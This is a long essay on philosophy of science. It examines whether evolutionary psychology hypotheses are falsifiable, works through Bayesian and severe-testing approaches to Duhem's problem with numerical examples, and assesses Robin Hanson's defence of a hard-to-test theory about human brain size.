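Evolutionary psychologists explain features of the human mind as adaptations, traits that spread because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In the late 1970s the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused people who explained traits this way of accepting any plausible story. Gould called the results "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. In *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026) answer this lasting accusation by describing three hypotheses from their field that they consider refuted.

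Costello and colleagues cite a survey in which 111 academics rated the statement that the field's theories are unfalsifiable. The average rating was 2.89 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint, so the average respondent was about neutral, though Costello and colleagues find the result worrying.

They describe the field as a Lakatosian research programme with four levels, which we can illustrate with one of their examples:

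1. **General theory.** Natural selection makes inherited traits more common if they help individuals, or relatives who carry the same genes, to reproduce.
2. **Middle-level theory.** Robert Trivers's theory of parental investment (1972) concerns how much each sex has to put into its offspring.
3. **Hypothesis.** The sex that invests more in offspring is choosier about mates, and the other sex competes harder for access to them.
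4. **Prediction.** Women want more time than men before deciding whether to have sex with someone.

Costello and colleagues treat the general theory as the core and the middle-level theories as its protective belt. When a prediction fails, researchers can revise the hypothesis without changing the levels above it. In 1990, David Buss and Lisa Dedden predicted that spreading rumours of promiscuity would damage a rival in any setting. Later work found that the tactic helps a woman competing for a long-term partner, but the researchers now expect it to backfire when men are looking for a brief affair. This revision is theoretically progressive because it predicts that the same rumour has opposite effects in the two settings. To call it empirically progressive as well, we would need evidence that the rumour makes a woman more attractive to men looking for a brief affair.

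Costello and colleagues also suggest testing whether a prediction can falsify a hypothesis by asking whether the hypothesis could still be true if the prediction turned out false. If it could, they say, the hypothesis isn't falsifiable by that prediction. Taken literally, nearly every hypothesis fails this test, since Duhem showed that the error may lie in an auxiliary assumption. They are less strict in practice. They use "falsified" for a direct contradiction and "refuted" for a wider body of evidence that undermines a hypothesis, and their three cases are mostly refutations.

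### Three hypotheses that did badly

**Changes in mate preference over the menstrual cycle.** According to the dual-mating hypothesis, women generally look for a long-term partner who will provide for them, but can also gain by having children with men who have better genes. The hypothesis predicts that on the fertile days of the cycle, women are more attracted to supposed signs of good genes, such as masculine or symmetrical faces and dominant behaviour.

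Early studies found that women's preferences in men shifted on fertile days. In 2014, one review of 134 results from 50 studies found small shifts in whom women preferred for brief relationships, but another review of 58 studies found no significant effect. Researchers then ran larger and more careful tests. One tracked the hormones of 584 women and found no link between fertile days and a preference for masculine faces. Another, with predictions registered in advance, used urine tests to identify fertile days in 157 women. The women found men more attractive on those days, but the increase was no larger for masculine men than for others.

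Costello and colleagues also mention that only about 1 to 2 per cent of children in historical populations had a father other than the presumed one. They rightly give this little weight. Nobody had worked out what rate the hypothesis implies, and jealous partners might keep the rate low whatever women prefer.

Calling the hypothesis refuted is a little strong. Some of its originators reviewed the evidence in 2023 and admitted that the early claims were too bold, but they doubted that the shifts are entirely absent. Other researchers have tried to keep the dual-mating idea without the shifts. If they can save it only by giving up the prediction that made it testable, Lakatos would call the change degenerating.

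The mate deprivation hypothesis holds that men evolved a mechanism that makes them more likely to commit rape when they have no other way to reproduce. It predicts more sexual violence among men who lack money, status or sexual partners.

In a 1996 study, 156 young heterosexual men answered questions about their sexual history, their expected earnings and whether they had ever used force to obtain sex. Expected earnings and parents' income made no difference to whether they reported using force. Men with more consensual partners were more likely to report it, the opposite of the prediction. A second study with similar methods had the same result, and in a Canadian sample the number of partners in adolescence was one of the strongest predictors of sexual coercion. Supporters of the hypothesis had pointed out that convicted rapists tend to be poor, but richer men may be better at avoiding accusations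 and convictions.

These results contradict the predictions more clearly than those in the first case. But they are less independent than they look, because studies that ask men about their own behaviour can all be wrong in the same way. Costello and colleagues add a study of 200 celebrities, which found much more sexual misconduct among famous men than among men in general. That comparison has a different weakness, because the public watches celebrities much more closely than other men.

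A defender could also say that the mechanism works within each man, making him more dangerous when he is deprived of partners than when he is not. Comparing different men wouldn't detect this if the men who most want many partners are also the most willing to use force. Researchers could test the idea by following the same men for years, so it wouldn't be an ad hoc rescue. But it would need its own evidence, and the comparisons between men give no reason to expect any.

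In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that genes associated with male homosexuality might persist if gay men help their relatives raise more children, because copies of those genes could spread through nieces and nephews. The hypothesis predicts that gay men give more to relatives than other men do, and that their help makes up for the children they don't have.

The evidence on the first prediction is mixed. Studies in Samoa found that the fa'afafine, males who live in a feminine role and are attracted to men, were somewhat more willing to help nieces and nephews. Researchers found a similar tendency among the muxes of Oaxaca, Mexico, but not in a comparable group among the Urak Lawoi of Thailand. In Canada, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, gay men didn't report investing more in relatives' children than heterosexual men did, and in one study they gave less money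 to their siblings.

The second prediction is much more demanding. A child inherits half of a parent's genes, while a niece or nephew shares on average a quarter of an uncle's. A man who has two fewer children must therefore add *n* nieces and nephews, where

*n* × 1/4 = 2 × 1/2

so *n* = 4. These have to be children who wouldn't have existed or survived without his help. Costello and colleagues say that no existing evidence comes close to this.

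The figure of four depends on an auxiliary assumption that Costello and colleagues question in a footnote. In many past societies, families arranged marriages and put strong pressure on everyone to have children, so men attracted to men often became fathers. If they had on average only one child fewer than other men, two extra nieces or nephews would have been enough. That makes Wilson's hypothesis easier to believe but also less necessary, because there would have been less to explain.

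### What would count against the levels above

The three failures are good evidence that hypotheses in evolutionary psychology can fail, but they hardly affect the levels above. Parental investment theory doesn't imply that women's tastes change over the month, and natural selection could work as biologists think even if gay uncles were no more generous than other uncles. Costello and colleagues report that the leading hypothesis about male homosexuality is now that genes that make some men gay also help their female relatives have more children. The field replaced one hypothesis with another and kept the core, which Lakatos would allow if the new hypothesis led to confirmed predictions.

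A middle-level theory can face a serious test of its own. Trivers's parental investment theory predicts that the sex that invests more in offspring will be choosier and the other sex will compete for mates. In most of the species that biologists had used to test the theory, females invest more, so they might be choosier for some unrelated reason. But males invest more in a few species, including Mormon crickets, red phalaropes and some pipefish and seahorses. Biologists found that males are choosier in these species and females compete for them, as the theory predicts. Costello and colleagues say that the opposite result would have refuted the theory. If the prediction had failed in only one species, biologists would probably have looked for something peculiar about that species, but failure in all of them would have been hard to explain away.

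Evolutionary psychologists don't say what would refute the general theory of natural selection. Darwin did, in *On the Origin of Species*, where he wrote that his theory would be refuted if some part of one species had formed exclusively for the good of another. Evolutionary psychologists' distinctive claim is that natural selection gave people many specialised mental mechanisms, for jobs such as choosing mates and avoiding disease. Someone can accept evolution and reject this claim, because they think much of our behaviour comes from general learning. How well supported the programme's core is therefore depends on whether that core is natural selection, for which the evidence is overwhelming but comes mostly from biology, or the claim about specialised mechanisms, which is much more open to dispute.

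Researchers disagree about whether evolutionary psychology has a settled core of central claims. Narvaez, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue that its best-known school depends on an adaptationist framework that biologists are still debating and revising. Egeland goes further in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, arguing that the field has no unifying research programme because its members disagree about the structure of mental mechanisms and even about how evolution shapes them. If Egeland is right, nobody can say which failures should count against the core until the field agrees on one.

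A well-supported general theory can also make researchers too confident in the hypotheses based on it. In *Two Cheers For Falsification*, the psychologist Michael McCullough says that he and his colleagues have strong beliefs about theory and weak ones about method, so after a bad result they can easily think of reasons why the experiment wasn't good enough. But the success of natural selection in biology gives very little support to any particular guess about human mating, and researchers shouldn't protect such a guess as if it were part of the core.

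### The commentaries and the reply

*American Psychologist*, which published the article, also printed commentaries by David Moore and David Geary. In *Components of evolutionary psychology are falsifiable*, Moore (2026) accepts that parts of the theory can fail, but objects that the Lakatosian framework shields the theory's central assumption from refutation. That assumption is that many human behavioural mechanisms evolved by natural selection. He thinks a good theory must be falsifiable, but that falsifiability is not enough to make a theory good. He also argues that natural selection only selects among traits that already exist, and that explaining how an adaptation arises in a person requires studying how that person develops. He thinks an evolutionary explanation will then often be unnecessary.

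In their reply to both commentaries, the authors say that Geary, a psychologist whose work on sex differences the article uses, agrees that the field's hypotheses are falsifiable. They accept Moore's point that falsifiability isn't enough and defend the field on other grounds, arguing that it combines many kinds of evidence, connects psychology with the rest of biology, and guides researchers to discoveries they wouldn't otherwise have looked for. They also argue that knowing what a trait is for has practical uses in biology and psychology.

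Moore's complaint about the shielded core isn't a strong objection by itself, since Lakatos thought every good programme had such a core. It matters more whether the programme makes progress, and the article has some evidence that it does. One group of researchers reasoned that a certain curve of the lower back helps women carry a pregnancy without injury, and so predicted that men would find it attractive. They took the best angle, 45.5 degrees, from the medical literature before showing men pictures of women with different curves, so the prediction was definite and they hadn't chosen the angle to fit men's tastes. As predicted, men preferred the curves closest to that angle. But 45.5 degrees may also be close to what men are used to seeing, and a taste for the familiar would then explain the result without a specialised mechanism.

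Costello and colleagues say what would count against their view that disgust evolved to protect us from disease. It would count against the view if people felt equal disgust at things that carry germs and things that don't, or if disgust didn't make them avoid infection. Finding that people can't smell illness in others would not refute it, because that would rule out only one way for disgust to work. This usefully shows which results matter most. But people would also pass the first two tests if they had simply learned, from their parents or from experience, to avoid what makes them ill. To test whether the mechanism evolved, researchers need to look for results that learning alone would not produce, such as strong disgust at a source of infection that people have had no chance to learn about.

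## Dividing the blame by probability

Lakatos judged a research programme by its record over many years, but he didn't say how much confidence supporters should lose in its core after one failed prediction. Two of his students, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, claimed that Bayes's theorem settles the questions he left open. Mayo (1996) quotes this claim in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* but disagrees with it.

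The theorem, or Bayes' rule, goes back to the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H once we have learned some evidence E:

P(H, given E) = P(E, given H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of H, from before we had the evidence, and the result is its posterior probability. Bayesian philosophers treat both as degrees of belief. The rule is often easier to use with odds. A probability of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9 to 1, and

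odds on H after E = odds on H before E × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how probable E is if H is true, divided by how probable E is if H is false.

### A theory and two detectors

Suppose a physicist uses a new detector to test a theory, H. The theory has done well so far, so she gives it a probability of 0.9. She is less sure of the auxiliary assumption A, that the detector works properly, and gives it 0.6. She treats H and A as independent, so the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If both are true, the detector can't show the result E. If at least one is false, it shows E half the time. She runs the test and sees E.

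| | Prior | Chance of E | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

She divides each product by their total, 0.23, to get the last column. The probability of H falls from 0.9 to about 0.78, and the probability of A falls from 0.6 to about 0.13, so the detector gets most of the blame.

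She could have reached the same figure for H by multiplying its odds by the probability that A was false:

9 × 0.4 = 3.6, and 3.6/4.6 ≈ 0.78

Next she tests another prediction of H with a different detector, which several laboratories have checked. She gives a probability of 0.95 to the assumption B, that this one works. The prediction fails again, with the same chances as before:

3.6 × 0.05 = 0.18, and 0.18/1.18 ≈ 0.15

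B falls only to about 0.81. The theory survived the first failure because she had good reason to doubt the detector. When she used one she trusted, failure counted more heavily against the theory.

Repeating the first experiment would not have had this effect. The first failure had already ruled out the case in which H and A are both true, and another failure is equally likely in the other three cases. The probability of H would have stayed at 0.78 however often the doubtful detector showed E.

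A supporter of H can therefore protect it by using poor equipment. With the doubtful detector, a failed prediction multiplies the odds on H by 0.4 and a successful one multiplies them by 1.6. With the checked detector, the figures are 0.05 and 1.95. Using the poor detector means that a success raises the odds slightly less, but a failure lowers them much less. McCullough's psychologists have strong beliefs about theory and weak ones about method, so their theories are protected in the same way, whether or not they intend it.

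### The Moon's acceleration

Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science in Amsterdam, introduced this way of dividing the blame in 1979, and Howson and Urbach made it popular. His example was the Moon, which appeared to be gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers considered it a triumph. Adams, who had also calculated the position of Neptune, later found a mistake in Laplace's work, so the same observations now conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and blamed the assumption that tidal friction and other effects don't noticeably change the speed of the Earth's rotation. If the Earth's rotation is slowing, the days get longer and the Moon seems to speed up.

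Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that the astronomers were reasonable. He gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption about the Earth's rotation a prior of 0.6, the same numbers as in the detector example. But in his calculation Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, and the assumption to 0.003.

The difference comes from the theory's rivals. In the detector example, someone who rejects H but trusts the detector has no trouble with E. But nearly all the serious alternatives to Newton's theory had as much trouble with the Moon as Newton's did. Dorling guessed that theories capable of producing such an effect made up only about 2 per cent of the probability that astronomers gave to all the rivals together. If *r* is that share, then

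odds on H after E = odds on H before E / (1 + *r* × odds on A)

With *r* = 0.02, this gives odds of 9/(1 + 0.02 × 1.5) ≈ 8.74, or a probability of 0.897. Dorling also tried starting with a probability of 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary assumption. The theory's probability fell only to 0.56, while the assumption's fell to 0.07. He concluded that how well the alternatives account for a result matters far more than which claim was more probable beforehand.

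The lesson of the second detector also needs qualifying, because securing the auxiliary assumptions exposes a theory to blame only when some rival can explain the failure. If only 2 per cent of the rivals to H had led the physicist to expect the second failure, H would have fallen from 0.78 to 0.72, and the checked detector from 0.95 to 0.08. This gives some support to Lakatos's advice to keep a theory until a better one arrives, and it fits the way astronomers treated Mercury's orbit before Einstein. But it is a little alarming that the physicist would be blaming a well-tested instrument because nobody had thought of another theory.

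Dorling thinks the social sciences are usually different, because there it is easy to find a plausible rival that predicts the awkward result. Most of Marx's rivals expected workers to become better off. Marx also had to be nearly certain that nothing would interfere with the workers' impoverishment, or he could not have predicted the revolution. With *r* close to 1 and A close to certain, nearly all the blame falls on the theory. Dorling makes the same point about Freud, who inferred from a patient's dream of white wolves that the patient had seen his parents having sex when he was very young. (Dorling says the patient was Little Hans, but it was the Wolf Man.) In Dorling's account the parents denied it. We would expect that denial if Freud was wrong and the parents were honest, even though a follower of Freud could say that they had repressed the memory.

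A failed prediction can even make a theory more probable. An iron cylinder hanging from a thread turns slightly when magnetised. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas predicted the size of this turn from the theory that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. Careful measurements differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as strong support for the theory, because without the currents there was hardly any reason to expect a turn of even roughly that size. Quantum theory later explained the discrepancy.

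### Strevens's formula

Michael Strevens, who later wrote *The Knowledge Machine*, published a more general treatment in 2001. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives the formula as

P(H, given E) = P(H) × (1 − P(A, given H)) / (1 − P(A, given H) × P(H))

For the first detector this is 0.9 × 0.4/0.46 ≈ 0.78, as before. The formula doesn't require H and A to be independent, and it can be used without estimating what the rivals predict. It implies that a failed prediction always lowers the probability of H, and lowers it more when A was well supported.

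It does this by assuming that E affects H only by showing that H and A are not both true. This assumption holds for the detector, because E is equally likely under the three remaining combinations of H and A. It fails for the Moon, where the formula gives 0.78 but Dorling's fuller calculation gives 0.897. It also fails for the iron cylinder, where the theory became more probable. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem.

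Strevens wanted to isolate the part of the change that comes from refuting the combination of H and A. He thought cases in which E affects H in some other way were probably rare, but the best-known example in the literature is one of them. His formula is a good first estimate when all we know is that a prediction failed. But we usually also know what happened instead, and a rival theory may have predicted it.

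### When a rescue is reasonable

Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, uses these ideas to explain why people keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence. He applies "ad hoc" to any unconfirmed assumption introduced to absorb such evidence, so the term covers Neptune as well as Vulcan. In his analysis, such an assumption has a low prior probability but makes the observation very probable. Whether a rescue is good depends on those two probabilities and on how probable the theory was to begin with.

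For example, suppose that only one assumption could save H, and that this assumption has a prior probability of 0.01 and would make the observation certain. If H is false, the observation has a probability of 0.5. Someone who started with H at 0.9 compares 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 with 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and H falls to about 0.15. Someone who started at 0.999 compares 0.00999 with 0.0005, and H stays at about 0.95. Only the second person can reasonably accept the rescue. Gershman stresses that such resistance need not come from wishful thinking, since it follows from Bayes' rule.

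Even a strong prior doesn't protect a belief forever. Ten failures that each multiply the odds by 0.4 would lower a believer's probability from 0.999 to below 0.1. To withstand any amount of evidence, a believer needs an assumption that explains it all away at once, and Gershman thinks conspiracy theories work like this. Suppose a believer gives a conspiracy theory a probability of 0.9, but gives only 0.3 to the assumption that official records are honest. Honest records would support the theory if it were true and contradict it if it were false. Then a record turns up that contradicts the theory.

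- If the believer thinks dishonest officials would be certain to produce such a record, the theory falls to 0.86 and stays there, however many more records appear.
- If the believer thinks dishonest officials would manage it only half the time, ten contrary records in a row bring the theory down to about 0.02.

The prior is the same in both cases. The belief that the officials never make mistakes protects the theory, but that belief is itself extravagant, and Robin Hanson argues that such extra assumptions lower a theory's prior. According to Gershman, theories are robust in this way when people expect a few hidden causes, each of which almost always produces its effects. He cites experiments in which four-year-olds saw a cause work only some of the time and inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

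People also seem to adjust the blame when their auxiliary assumptions change. In an experiment by Gershman and three colleagues, volunteers chose between two mines that yielded gold or rocks. The experimenters told some volunteers that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, and told others that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Rocks are better evidence of a poor mine when a tycoon is interfering than when a bandit is, and the volunteers learned more from bad results with the tycoon. They also leaned towards optimism overall, which may have been wishful thinking.

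If a psychologist can choose people's priors after seeing what they believe, any belief will look rational. Gershman answers that the Bayesian account is falsifiable when researchers measure the prior and the likelihoods beforehand, because Bayes' rule then allows only one posterior. In such tests, people usually use both the prior and the likelihoods but don't follow the rule exactly. Nobody had systematically tested his account of auxiliary assumptions this way when he wrote.

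### Where the numbers come from

Deborah Mayo calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem: given that scientists blamed the auxiliary assumption, find probabilities that would justify them. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, points out that anyone can do the exercise in reverse. If the physicist had given 0.6 to the theory and 0.9 to the detector, the theory would have fallen to 0.13 and the detector to 0.78. Both calculations are correct, so the arithmetic doesn't show whether the theory or the detector is at fault.

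Dorling replies that he chose numbers that plausibly describe what astronomers thought, and that the conclusion hardly depends on them. He estimates that different astronomers would have given the assumption about the Earth's rotation a probability anywhere from a little under 0.5 to about 0.99. Even starting at 0.99, the assumption's probability would have fallen to 0.165, while that of Newton's theory would have fallen only to 0.75.

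A second reply is that disagreements about priors shrink as good evidence comes in. If three physicists start by giving H probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the two failures lower these to about 0.02, 0.15 and 0.66. A third failure, with another thoroughly checked detector, brings all three below 0.1. This works only if the physicists agree on how much to trust the detectors and what to expect if H is false.

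That last condition causes the most trouble. "H is false" covers every alternative to H, including theories that nobody has thought of, and Mayo doubts that anyone can say how probable an observation would be if one of those were true. Dorling's 2 per cent includes a guess about them. An astronomer in 1860 who made a similar guess about Mercury's orbit could not have allowed for general relativity. Mayo mentions the philosopher Abner Shimony's advice to keep priors fairly low to leave room for unknown theories. Lower priors make a real difference, because if the physicist had started with H at 0.7, the first failure would have brought it down to 0.48.

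Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, defends Bayesianism but accepts that new theories are a problem for it, because nobody has given them a prior. Even if a new theory was always part of "H is false", nobody had decided what share of that probability belonged to it. Hartmann regards this as work still to be done and argues that a philosophical theory, like a scientific one, can be worth keeping despite unsolved problems. That is reasonable, but until someone solves this problem, a Bayesian can only judge a theory against the rivals people know about.

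### Models that are all false

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi use Bayesian methods but reject the usual philosophy behind them. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), they say that every model used in social science is false, and that everyone knows it. It is then strange to calculate which model is most probably true, and doing so can hide the fact that all the models are bad.

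Bayes' rule can give a high probability to a model that fits the data badly if the other models considered fit even worse. Suppose an analyst considers only two models of a coin, one in which the chance of heads is 0.5 and one in which it is 0.6, and thinks them equally probable. If the coin lands heads 90 times in 100, Bayes' rule gives the second model a probability of more than 0.999999, although the chance of getting so many heads under that model is less than one in a billion. An analyst who simulated a few hundred tosses from the second model and compared them with the data would see at once that it fits badly.

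Gelman and Shalizi recommend checks of this kind and describe how they used them to study American voters. Their first model assumed that some states lean more Republican than others, and that income affects votes equally in every state. When they plotted its predictions against the survey results, the two didn't match. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. That model failed too after the 2008 election, and they expanded it again. They used Bayes' rule to work out what each model implied, and then looked for places where it was wrong, which is close to what Popper recommended. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

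In the comments on Gelman's blog post *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation*, a reader suggested that Gelman wants models that work, whereas many philosophers want to know how a rational person should change their mind, and use probabilities to represent degrees of belief. Gelman replied that he didn't think it made sense to talk about the probability that a hypothesis is true, though he granted that it can be useful in many settings.

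Critics also found gaps in the alternative. John Kruschke argued that judging whether a model fits is itself an inference, which a Bayesian could describe with a larger set of models. Mayo asked how large a mismatch must be to count against a model. In *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi conceded that Kruschke might be right and that they were still struggling with Mayo's question.

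### Severe testing

In her own account, Mayo asks how good a test was at finding mistakes instead of assigning probabilities to theories. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits the hypothesis and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

The physicist's first experiment fails this standard as a test of the detector. E has a probability of one half if only the detector is faulty, and the same probability if only the theory is false, so the experiment can't distinguish these cases. The detector gets more of the blame in the Bayesian calculation because the physicist trusted the theory more to begin with. If only the theory is false, she would be blaming a good detector. Mayo thinks scientists shouldn't blame the detector in such a case until they have separate evidence against it.

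To get that evidence, the physicist could point the detector at a source she already understands. Suppose a working detector always passes this check and a faulty one fails it 95 times in 100. If the detector passes, the claim that it works has survived a severe test, regardless of what anyone thinks of H.

A Bayesian would recommend the same check. If the detector passes, the probability of H falls from 0.78 to about 0.23, although no further prediction has failed. If the detector fails, the probability returns to 0.9, because in this example a faulty detector's reading is no evidence about the theory.

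In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen that seemed to show atoms giving off particles under bombardment, and Rutherford's assistants saw none. James Chadwick settled the dispute by testing the observers, and found that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been there. Nobody had to decide how probable either side's physics was. Mayo draws the same lesson from Duhem's comparison of the physicist with a doctor. A doctor can test for a throat infection without first listing every other illness that might explain the symptoms.

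After the 1919 eclipse, even committed supporters of Newton soon accepted that starlight had bent by more than his theory allowed. Some of them suggested causes other than the Sun's gravity, such as gas around the Sun. Eddington and his colleagues calculated that the gas would have to be far denser than anyone could believe at that distance from the Sun. Their calculation didn't depend on how strongly anyone believed Newton's theory. Mayo calls this blocking a rescue of the theory.

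Severe testing also explains what is wrong with revising a failed hypothesis until some version fits the data. Suppose a researcher expects a chemical to cause lung cancer, finds no sign that it does, and starts looking at other diseases. If the chemical is harmless and he checks a hundred unrelated diseases, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, he has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent effect. His new hypothesis will fit the data well, but it has not been severely tested, because he would probably have found an apparent effect even if the chemical were harmless.

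Followers of Popper can take a similar approach. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that they can handle Duhem's problem as well as Bayesians do by measuring how well each auxiliary assumption has stood up to tests and using that to decide where to look for the error.

Ignoring priors can be misleading, however. Suppose a company screens 1,000 compounds, of which one works. Its test always passes the one that works and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the others. About 50 useless compounds will pass along with the good one, so a compound that has passed a fairly severe test still has only about a 2 per cent chance of working. Mayo allows probabilities for hypotheses that result from a random process, such as drawing a compound from this batch, but she doesn't think Newton's law is that kind of hypothesis.

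The two accounts differ most when nobody can test the auxiliary assumption separately, or when someone has to act before anyone can do so. Suppose the physicist must decide tonight whether to buy a new detector. On Mayo's account, nobody has yet shown where the fault lies. Bayes' rule gives her a probability of 0.87 that the detector is faulty, which she can weigh against the price, but that figure is only as reliable as the opinions she started with.

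## Robin Hanson's defence of theories that are hard to test

On the Bayesian view, supporters of a theory should be able to say what would make it less probable, but they don't have to name an observation that would refute it. The economist Robin Hanson appealed to this view when a reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, asked him what would disprove his theory of why humans have such big brains.

### The exchange about privacy

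Hanson calls the theory "homo hypocritus" and sets it out in *What Virtue Privacy?*. Other primates already needed big brains for their complicated social strategies, but they had few norms to enforce. Language allowed humans to have norms, and to punish both those who broke them and those who let offenders off. Hanson thinks humans could have managed with smaller brains if everyone had enforced the norms fairly. Instead they learned to coordinate secretly and evade norms selectively, which took the biggest brains of all.

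Hanson uses privacy as part of his evidence. A norm is easier to escape if few people know that you have broken it, so the theory predicts that people will guard secrets and disapprove of gossip. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended privacy in 1998 as a way of avoiding needless conflict. In one of his examples, from the novel *The Golden Bowl*, a wife shows her husband that she knows about his affair by letting him see a broken bowl, so neither has to discuss it. Hanson replies that the conflicts people avoid this way mostly come from other norms, such as a norm that a betrayed wife must end the marriage.

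A reader commented that if the theory was scientific, some set of possibilities would disprove it, and otherwise it was closer to a religion. For example, the reader said, a rabbit fossil from the Precambrian, long before mammals existed, "would destroy the theory of evolution". Hanson answered that falsification "just isn't how most of academia works, nor should it be". He quoted a Wikipedia article's claim that philosophers of science had never seriously preferred Popper's view to "probabilistic induction".

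Hanson was largely right about academia. Gelman wrote in 2015 that social scientists have always had to theorise "without sharp confirmation or falsification". He also quoted a report of a workshop where several philosophers said that Bayesian confirmation theory had replaced Popper's, though he thought the report was wrong on this point. But another of Hanson's readers followed the Wikipedia article's footnote and found that the Bayesians were only one of three camps of philosophers. That reader thought nearly all of these philosophers agree that evidence must be able to count against a scientific theory, and that they reject Popper because he denied that a theory gains support by surviving tests.

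Several commenters thought Hanson had missed the point. One wrote that Popper's mistakes don't excuse anyone from considering evidence against their own theory. Another, Jess Riedel, restated the demand without relying on Popper, asking which feasible new experiments would give evidence for or against the theory. If there were none, Riedel wondered how anyone could be confident in it, given how many other theories of similar complexity would fit the existing data. A third reader defended Hanson, saying he had stated the theory and people could judge for themselves what would count against it. That defence works for a precise theory, but when a theory is loosely stated, its author often has to say what it was supposed to rule out.

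Hanson could have answered Riedel from his own post. He begins it by saying that our love of privacy seems to support the theory, so evidence that people didn't care about privacy would have counted against it. The post also suggests a sharper test. If Hanson is right, people should want privacy mainly where a norm would force somebody to react. Nagel thought we also need it for grief and the fear of death, because being watched inhibits us. Researchers could test this by asking people what they keep private even when nobody would punish them for it. One commenter valued privacy "extremely highly" because unreasonable people might punish harmless behaviour. That person wants to evade other people's norms, whereas Hanson says the core function of privacy may be to evade norms we endorse ourselves.

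### An argument from the structure of a system

Hanson's reply in the thread was mostly an appeal to what philosophers believe. We can reconstruct a stronger defence from the ideas of Duhem and Lakatos, though Hanson didn't give it there:

1. A system of thought contains many claims, some central and some outlying.
2. Data usually test one outlying claim.
3. That claim can be false while the central claims are true.
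4. So one failed prediction need not count against the system.

The main claim of *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which Hanson wrote with Kevin Simler, is that hidden motives are common and important. To make that case, they write, "we don't need to be right about everything". They expected most readers to accept about 70 per cent of the book.

A system contains many claims, and Hanson's post has claims about primates, language, gossip and privacy as well as the central one about brains. The argument works only if someone says which claims are central before the results come in. If Hanson decided that privacy was a side issue only after a study contradicted his claim about it, he could do the same with any other claim. The only central claim left might be that some people are sometimes hypocrites, which is true but doesn't explain why brains grew.

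It is less clear that data usually test one outlying claim. Duhem argued that a failed prediction casts doubt on everything used to derive it, and this often includes the core. An article in Scientific American makes this point about the Precambrian rabbit. Scientists would need theories from physics, chemistry and geology to identify and date the bone, so a contradiction with evolution would be a conflict between two sets of theories. The error could be in the theory of evolution, but it could also be in the methods for dating rocks.

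Some outlying claims are independent of the core. Hanson suggests, for example, that people don't mind making a norm stronger when they expect to evade it. If that turned out to be false, brains could still have grown for the reason he gives, but the core might be less probable than before. In the same way, a suspect could still be guilty if his fingerprints weren't on the safe, but the police would be a little less sure of it.

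### Successes and failures at the same level

The main objection to the argument is that a core which no failure can touch gains nothing from successes at the same level. This follows from the rules of probability. Before anyone tests a prediction,

P(core) = P(success) × P(core, given success) + P(failure) × P(core, given failure)

The probability of the core today is an average of its probabilities after a success and after a failure, so if failure would leave it unchanged, success must too. The essay *Update Yourself Incrementally* says that every expectation of evidence comes with "an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence".

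Suppose the core has a probability of 0.6, and a prediction would come true 80 per cent of the time if the core is true and 50 per cent of the time if it is false. A success then raises the core's probability to about 0.71, and a failure lowers it to about 0.38. If five such predictions succeed and five fail, the probability ends up at about 0.14. A supporter who counted the successes but called the failures irrelevant to the core would put it at 0.94.

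This matters for Hanson because he relies on successes in outlying areas. In *A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain*, he explains that he and Simler made their claims plausible partly by covering many areas of life in one book. If finding hidden motives in schools and hospitals makes hidden motives in charity more believable, then failing to find them there must make hidden motives in charity less believable.

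The expected gain and loss in the core's probability have to balance, but a single success can raise it far more than a single failure lowers it. Suppose the core starts with a probability of 0.5, and a surprising prediction has a 10 per cent chance of coming true if the core is true and a 1 per cent chance if it is false. Success would raise the core's probability to 0.91, while failure would lower it only to 0.48. The reconstructed argument is nearly right in this case, since one failed prediction hardly matters. But ten such failures would lower the probability to 0.28.

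*I defy the data* sets much the same limit. Its author refused to believe one surprising study of prayer, without suggesting what might be wrong with it, and soon heard that it had been retracted. But *I defy the data* allows this only for a single experiment. After several, anyone who wants to keep the theory has to find a specific fault in the data.

### Why one rabbit would not destroy evolution

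The demand for a disproof also used a poor example, the Precambrian rabbit. *Can scientific theories be falsified?* (2020), a reply to the Scientific American article, says that scientists wouldn't give up evolution because of one such fossil. They would check the date, ask whether the rabbit had got into older rock, and want to see more than one fossil. The reply still defends falsification, arguing that refuting a theory can be difficult without being impossible.

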